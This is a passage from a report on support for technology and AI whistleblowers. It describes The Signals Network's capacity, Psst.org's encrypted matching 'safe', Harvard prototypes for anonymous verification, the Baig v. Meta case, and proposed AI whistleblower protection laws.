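People still go to newspapers first, mainly because a newspaper, unlike a regulator, doesn't need a law to enforce before it can act. No American agency had an obvious duty to act on moderators' wages in Nairobi, but TIME could put the story on its cover. A newspaper can also report on an AI system that is dangerous but legal. Publicity can also restrain an employer. The Handbook quotes the whistleblower lawyers Tom Devine and Tarek Maassarani, who think an aggressive call from *60 Minutes* can do more to stop retaliation than 100 hours of a top lawyer's time. A reporter who interviews many employees also makes it harder to tell which of them spoke first.

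A source with a plausible securities or fraud claim can often go to both the regulator and the press, as Haugen did, though it is safer to file with the regulator first. If a source knows of a danger but has no such claim, the press may be the only recipient likely to act, but disclosures to the press have the least legal protection.

### General guides and individual support

Most people who face this choice will never be clients of The Signals Network, but they can read its guides. In November 2021, a month after the Handbook appeared, the group began to reissue the Handbook's legal chapter as short leaflets called "Tech Whistleblowing Essentials". The self-assessment questions, NDAs, lawyers and the glossary each have their own leaflet, so a worker who has just found an NDA in her severance papers doesn't have to read the whole guide. The leaflet on lawyers lists The Signals Network first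 among the groups that make referrals, so a reader can also seek individual help from the organisation whose free guides she is reading, if it has room for her.

The Signals Network has become much less likely to have room for new sources. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from its *289% increase in 2025!* (2025), and those for 2025 come from its impact report.

| Year | Requests | People supported | Supported, as a share of requests |
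|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 102 | 45 | 44% |
| 2024 | 151 | 40 | 26% |
| 2025 | 556 | 79 | 14% |

Some of the extra requests may have come from people outside the group's remit, so the shares may overstate how many suitable cases it turned away. But the 2025 figures suggest that it had reached its limit. It supported 56 people in the first half of the year and only 23 more in the second half, when it received another 307 requests. Its grant fund had nearly run out that April, and the group considered cutting staff before donors gave more money.

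The Signals Network received another 420 requests in six months of 2026, according to its *TSN Blog*. Its current budget divided by the 79 people it supported in 2025 comes to roughly $9,300 each. If requests kept coming at that pace and the group again supported about one in four, as it did in 2024, it would support some 210 people a year, at a cost of nearly $2 million. The new MacArthur grant provides $50,000 a year more than the previous one, enough to support about five people. The group already supports more than a few dozen people a year, but it is unlikely to reach several hundred on its present income.

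Training journalists may help more sources for the same money, because one well-prepared reporter can look after many sources. The group planned free online courses for early 2026. *GIJN 2025*, a set of slides by the group's executive director (Halgand-Mishra, 2025), covers how to give a distressed source some control over an interview and what to do if the source mentions suicide.

Journalists also influence who finds the group. In 2024 three quarters of the people it supported were referred by reporters, lawyers, former whistleblowers and other partners, which favours insiders who already know such people. Recently, several people have come to the group because ChatGPT recommended it. In *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots*, Halgand-Mishra acknowledges the irony but tells anyone thinking of disclosing sensitive information to avoid chatbots, since nobody can be sure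 what happens to the conversations.

### AI company employees, and who runs the group now

Employees of AI companies are eligible for all the support described above, but probably few have received it. Technology and AI together made up 11% of the cases that the group supported in 2025, compared with 26% for government, according to The Signals Network's *2025 in focus*. That 11% is about nine people, some of whom may not have worked in AI. The only 2025 case to become public was that of Victoria Flores, a former commander in a Californian sheriff's office who raised concerns about deaths in custody. The other 78 people supported that year remain anonymous, and some may have worked for an AI developer, but none of the people profiled on the group's impact page did.

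The Signals Network's work on AI is more visible in its political advocacy. In June 2025 it backed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress. That December it signed a letter from the National Whistleblower Center (2025) urging Congress not to override state AI laws, some of which protect workers who report risks. The Signals Network's funders in 2025 included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

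Delphine Halgand-Mishra has led the group since before the Handbook appeared. Margaux Ewen, who came from the democracy organisation Freedom House, directs the protection programme. The Signals Network's *Our Team* lists six people. None of them has the title of legal director, although the fund's rules still require a team led by a legal director to make the first assessment of each application.

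Jennifer Gibson used to hold that post. She helped support Motaung, according to TIME, and MacGann, according to Psst.org's *Tech Whistleblower Support Organization Psst.org Appoints Jennifer Gibson as Executive Director* (2026). She left and in 2024 co-founded Psst.org, which she has run since February 2026. The two organisations seem to be on good terms. Psst.org signed the same letter to Congress. The Signals Network's *Board, Advisors and Friends* lists Psst.org's board chair, the whistleblower lawyer Mary Inman, among the supporters it calls "Friends", along with Ozoma and Motaung.

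## Psst.org: holding concerns until other insiders report the same thing

Psst.org is a small nonprofit that gives insiders in technology and government free legal advice. It also offers to keep their information in encrypted storage until someone else reports something similar. Its three founders set it up in September 2024 and came from organisations that had written parts of the Tech Worker Handbook. Amber Scorah had been president of Lioness, while Jennifer Gibson and Rebecca Petras, a former journalist who ran operations, came from The Signals Network. Psst's *About US* lists two whistleblowers on the board, Mark MacGann of the Uber Files and Ed Pierson, a former Boeing manager who spoke out about the 737 MAX.

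*Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reported that Psst.org had five employees and a network of outside lawyers. According to CJR's *Whisper Networking* (2025), its seed money came from the Silicon Valley Community Fund, a regional charity, and from individual donors whom the founders declined to name. An insider at a technology company might reasonably ask who those donors are before trusting Psst.org with a secret.

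### Three pieces of one story

During the war in Gaza, three insiders at Meta had information about how the company was moderating posts. Gibson told CJR that each knew part of the story and was working with a different journalist or, in one case, a civil society group. The story never came out. The three had no safe way to look for one another, and nobody helping them had all the information.

Gibson expects more cases like this. She thinks technology companies learned from Frances Haugen's disclosures to restrict access to information and watch their staff more closely, so fewer insiders now know a large part of any story. She said in GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* that people were coming for help with "important information, but not enough to risk everything".

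These insiders face the first-mover problem, and asking around the office for colleagues who share their concern could expose them. MacGann admitted that he waited many months for others at Uber to step forward first. Better lawyers and more generous grants make speaking out easier for people who have already decided to do it. Petras argues that this support will never produce enough information to hold companies accountable, because too few people make that decision.

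### How the safe works

Psst.org opened its "safe" on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. It runs on Hush Line, an open-source tip line. An insider with a concern goes through these steps:

1. She answers questions about whether she is using a work device or network. If she is, she gets instructions for clearing her browser's stored data and moving to a personal device.
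2. She chooses what should happen to her information. She can speak to a lawyer at once, anonymously if she prefers, or tell the lawyers to do nothing unless someone else turns up with a similar concern.
3. She picks her industry, employer and subject from drop-down lists and writes her account, which her browser encrypts. Psst.org does not accept large dumps of documents.
4. Psst.org's lawyers check whether her details match those of another depositor.
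5. If they do, the lawyers ask each depositor whether she wants advice on going forward together. They put the two in touch only if both consent.

The group can then approach a regulator, a member of Congress or a journalist, or begin a lawsuit, and its members can stay anonymous. Scorah said Psst.org develops a story before offering it to a reporter who specialises in the subject. CJR also described an option to leave a deposit locked away and decide later, but GIJN reported afterwards that this was not yet working.

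Psst describes the safe as an information escrow, and an invented example shows why one might help. An engineer at an AI company knows that her team skipped a safety test. A colleague in sales has seen a document assuring investors that the company ran every test, and has begun to doubt it. The engineer knows of a danger but not of any broken law, and her colleague has only a suspicion. Together they may have evidence that the company misled investors, which they could take to the SEC. A match could therefore turn the engineer's unprotected concern into a legally protected disclosure.

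### How likely a match is

The chance of a match depends on how many people share a concern and how willing they are to deposit it. Suppose 10 insiders at a company share a concern, and each independently has a 0.1 probability of depositing it in the safe. The chance that nobody does is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the chance that exactly one does is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39%, which leaves 26% for two or more. With 20 insiders, the chance of at least two deposits rises to 61%, but it is again 26% if each is only half as likely to deposit.

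Real colleagues do not decide independently. An alarming product launch might lead several of them to use the safe in the same week, while a hunt for leakers might deter them all. Still, the arithmetic shows why matching can fail even when a concern is widespread, and why publicity matters so much to Psst.org, since insiders can't use the safe if they have never heard of it.

So far Psst.org has mostly provided free lawyers. It received about 100 requests for support in its first year, 55 of them through a test version of the safe. Gibson told GIJN that most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. If that was true of the 55, fewer than 28 were waiting for a match, and they were spread over the whole technology industry and the government. The system had found at least one match, but she could give no details about it. She hoped for a couple of hundred requests by the end of the second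 year, with more people using the matching.

Gibson loosely modelled the safe on Callisto Vault, which helps college students who report a sexual assault find others who have named the same attacker. Callisto can match reports by a detail that uniquely identifies the perpetrator. "AI safety" at a company with thousands of employees is a much vaguer label, so a lawyer has to judge whether two reports concern the same thing.

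Someone who deposits her information and waits also gets no individual advice until a match arrives, which may never happen. AIWI's *Psst*, the Psst.org entry in a directory for AI workers, advises people to make contact as early as possible, because early advice makes it easier to reduce the risks. Someone who already fears for her job, or thinks the danger is close, should probably choose the lawyer.

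### Who could open the safe

A lawyer at Psst.org has access to the decryption key, and an employer could sue to obtain it. Attorney–client privilege is the main defence, but it works only against opponents who respect the law. An employer might also argue that a deposit left to wait for a match was not privileged because it was not a request for legal advice.

Using a browser brings a smaller risk. On each visit, an insider has to trust both her browser and the server that delivers the page, so the safe is marginally less secure than an app such as Signal. The safe also carries messages in only one direction, so any further conversation continues on an encrypted messaging app. Micah Lee, an engineer on Hush Line, told TIME that the tool has "some security and usability tradeoffs" but fills a need for something encrypted and easy to use.

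A match also doesn't prevent retaliation. Whistleblower Aid's six Meta clients made their disclosure as a group, and the two who still worked there lost their jobs. Disclosing as a group does make it harder for an employer to tell who supplied which fact, at least at first.

Gibson concedes these limits, but she thinks relying on the few people willing to wreck their careers is even riskier. She has also described a version of the safe in which a language model on a closed system would match deposits, and lawyers would read one only if a similar one arrived. In August 2025, Jones reported that staff still matched deposits themselves while Psst.org developed an algorithm.

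### Harvard's designs for a better safe

Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab worked with Psst.org in 2025 on ways to match deposits without a person reading them. The lab also looked for ways for an insider to prove where she works without giving her name. Nora Trapp, a senior engineer at the lab, describes three methods of proof.

One method relies on the internet addresses that large organisations own. Someone who connects from Apple's block of addresses is probably at Apple, but Apple can normally see which sites people visit from its network. The lab's prototype therefore uses domain fronting, which disguises the connection as a visit to an ordinary website. Once the server has checked the address, it issues a signed token stating that an anonymous user was recently on the company's network. The method does not work for small firms without their own addresses, and visitors to an office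 might pass the test. It also requires the insider to contact Psst.org from her employer's network, contrary to the safe's current instructions.

Another method uses sites such as LinkedIn, which may already have verified her work email address. A prototype browser extension produces cryptographic proof of that verification while hiding her name and the full address. Former employees can use it too, if they verified the address before they left.

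The lab has also posted an online demonstration that uses a grocery list. The insider receives a randomly generated list and emails it from her work account to her personal one, so her employer sees only an email about groceries. She then uploads the email she received. Company mail servers commonly attach a cryptographic signature to outgoing mail, which proves that the message came from the company. The random list proves that she sent it, since nobody else would have known what to write.

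These methods can confirm where someone works, but not whether she is telling the truth. A manager trying to find a leaker would pass every check. Trapp expects lawyers and journalists to weed out spurious reports later, so people would still need to judge the reports even if matching were automatic.

The lab built a prototype called the Rendezvous Protocol to match reports. The insider's device encrypts her report so that only the chosen recipient can read it, then splits the encrypted text into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organisations. With five servers, for instance, any three fragments might be enough to rebuild a report. When another report arrives about the same company and subject, the servers release their fragments, and the recipient can reassemble and decrypt both reports. If the servers' operators conspired to release a report early, they would still have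 only encrypted text.

This would partly address the worry about lawsuits, because a court order against Psst.org alone should yield a key but no unmatched reports to open with it. However, the servers can compare only labels. If one engineer reports a falsified test under "fraud" and another reports it under "AI safety", the protocol would miss the connection, though a lawyer who read both reports might see it.

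The lab also explored secure hardware, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. A depositor's device can check which program is running there before sending anything. But the depositor would have to trust the manufacturer, and some of these products have had security flaws. Psst.org has advertised a roughly three-month contract for an engineer to build the next safe with such hardware, drawing on the lab's prototypes. Until that version is in use, depositors depend on the discretion of Psst.org's lawyers.

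### Microsoft, The Knot and WhatsApp

Psst.org's best-known cases involved groups or individuals who needed legal help, and none is publicly known to have begun with a match. In one of its first cases, former Microsoft employees disclosed that the company was selling AI to oil companies while promoting AI as a way to cut carbon emissions. One of them, Holly Alpine, spoke publicly, and Karen Hao reported the story in The Atlantic. Gibson told TIME that Microsoft could not immediately identify the source because several people had come forward. Psst.org was already representing the group when the safe opened, so matching did not bring them together.

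Three former employees of The Knot, a wedding website, accused it of cheating advertisers and creating a culture of fear. AIWI lists this among the Psst.org team's cases, but how the three came together is not public.

Attaullah Baig's case is the best documented. He joined WhatsApp in 2021 and, by his account, found that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and that attackers were taking over 100,000 accounts a day. He wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in January 2024. He filed a report with the SEC that November and told Zuckerberg about it in December. Meta fired him in February 2025, citing poor performance, and he sued in September (Bloomberg Government, *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*, 2025).

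WhatsApp called his claims distorted. It denied that he had been head of security and described him as a junior engineering manager with several directors above him. Gibson produced emails in which Meta employees had used the title. The company also noted that the US Department of Labor had dismissed his retaliation complaint. CyberScoop quoted a February 2025 letter in which the department's investigators found that his allegations "did not make a prima facie showing". Baig maintained in his lawsuit that the department had not reached a final decision.

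In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed Baig's suit but allowed him to try again. She found that he had not given enough facts to show that he had reported securities fraud, wire fraud or breaches of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* reports that his concerns were about cybersecurity, not the internal accounting controls that the rules cover. The ruling did not decide whether WhatsApp was secure. Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* reports that Meta has since asked her to dismiss the fourth version of his complaint permanently, arguing that it still does not show that the managers responsible knew of his protected reports.

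Baig's experience shows a risk of the investor argument that Haugen's lawyers used. He had gone to the SEC before Meta fired him, yet the judge was not satisfied that what he reported fell within the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A worker who turns a safety concern into a securities complaint needs to identify the relevant rule as well as the danger, preferably with a lawyer's help before she files. Psst.org advised Baig on his disclosure and found him an employment lawyer at no cost to him. Whistleblower Aid also offers this kind of ordinary legal support.

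### When an AI company has broken no law

Insiders at AI companies may have concerns about conduct that breaks no rule. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, presents Psst.org as experienced with concerns that are "perhaps not illegal" but that the public or a regulator should know about. This makes Psst.org a good first contact for an engineer who can report a danger but no violation, and who cannot find a lawyer to work on contingency. Psst.org charges no fees and has a small defence fund. It does not handle classified information, and it refers purely personal employment disputes to other lawyers.

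Psst.org's lawyers can tell a worker which laws might protect her, but those laws may not cover her concern. California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects a worker who warns of a danger only if the risk is "catastrophic". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes this threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An engineer's fear that a chatbot would lead a dozen vulnerable users to harm themselves would fall well short of that. Most other states protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception.

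The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would set a lower bar, protecting AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and Psst.org and The Signals Network support it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote, but neither version had become law when they wrote in August.

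AI workers have already acted together without a safe. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. But they had to find one another first, which may be harder for someone on a small, closely watched team. Such a team may also have too few people who could use the safe for it to produce a match.

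AIWI can help such a person before she chooses a lawyer. Its Contact Hub lists organisations that support whistleblowers, with their fees, the countries they cover, the cases they take and whether they accept anonymous approaches. AIWI also has a group of technical advisers, Third Opinion, whose expertise Psst.org can use in AI cases. A lawyer can explain what an engineer's NDA allows, but may be unable to judge whether her test results are alarming or routine. If she is the only person on her team who is worried, an outside expert may be able to tell her whether her concern is justified.
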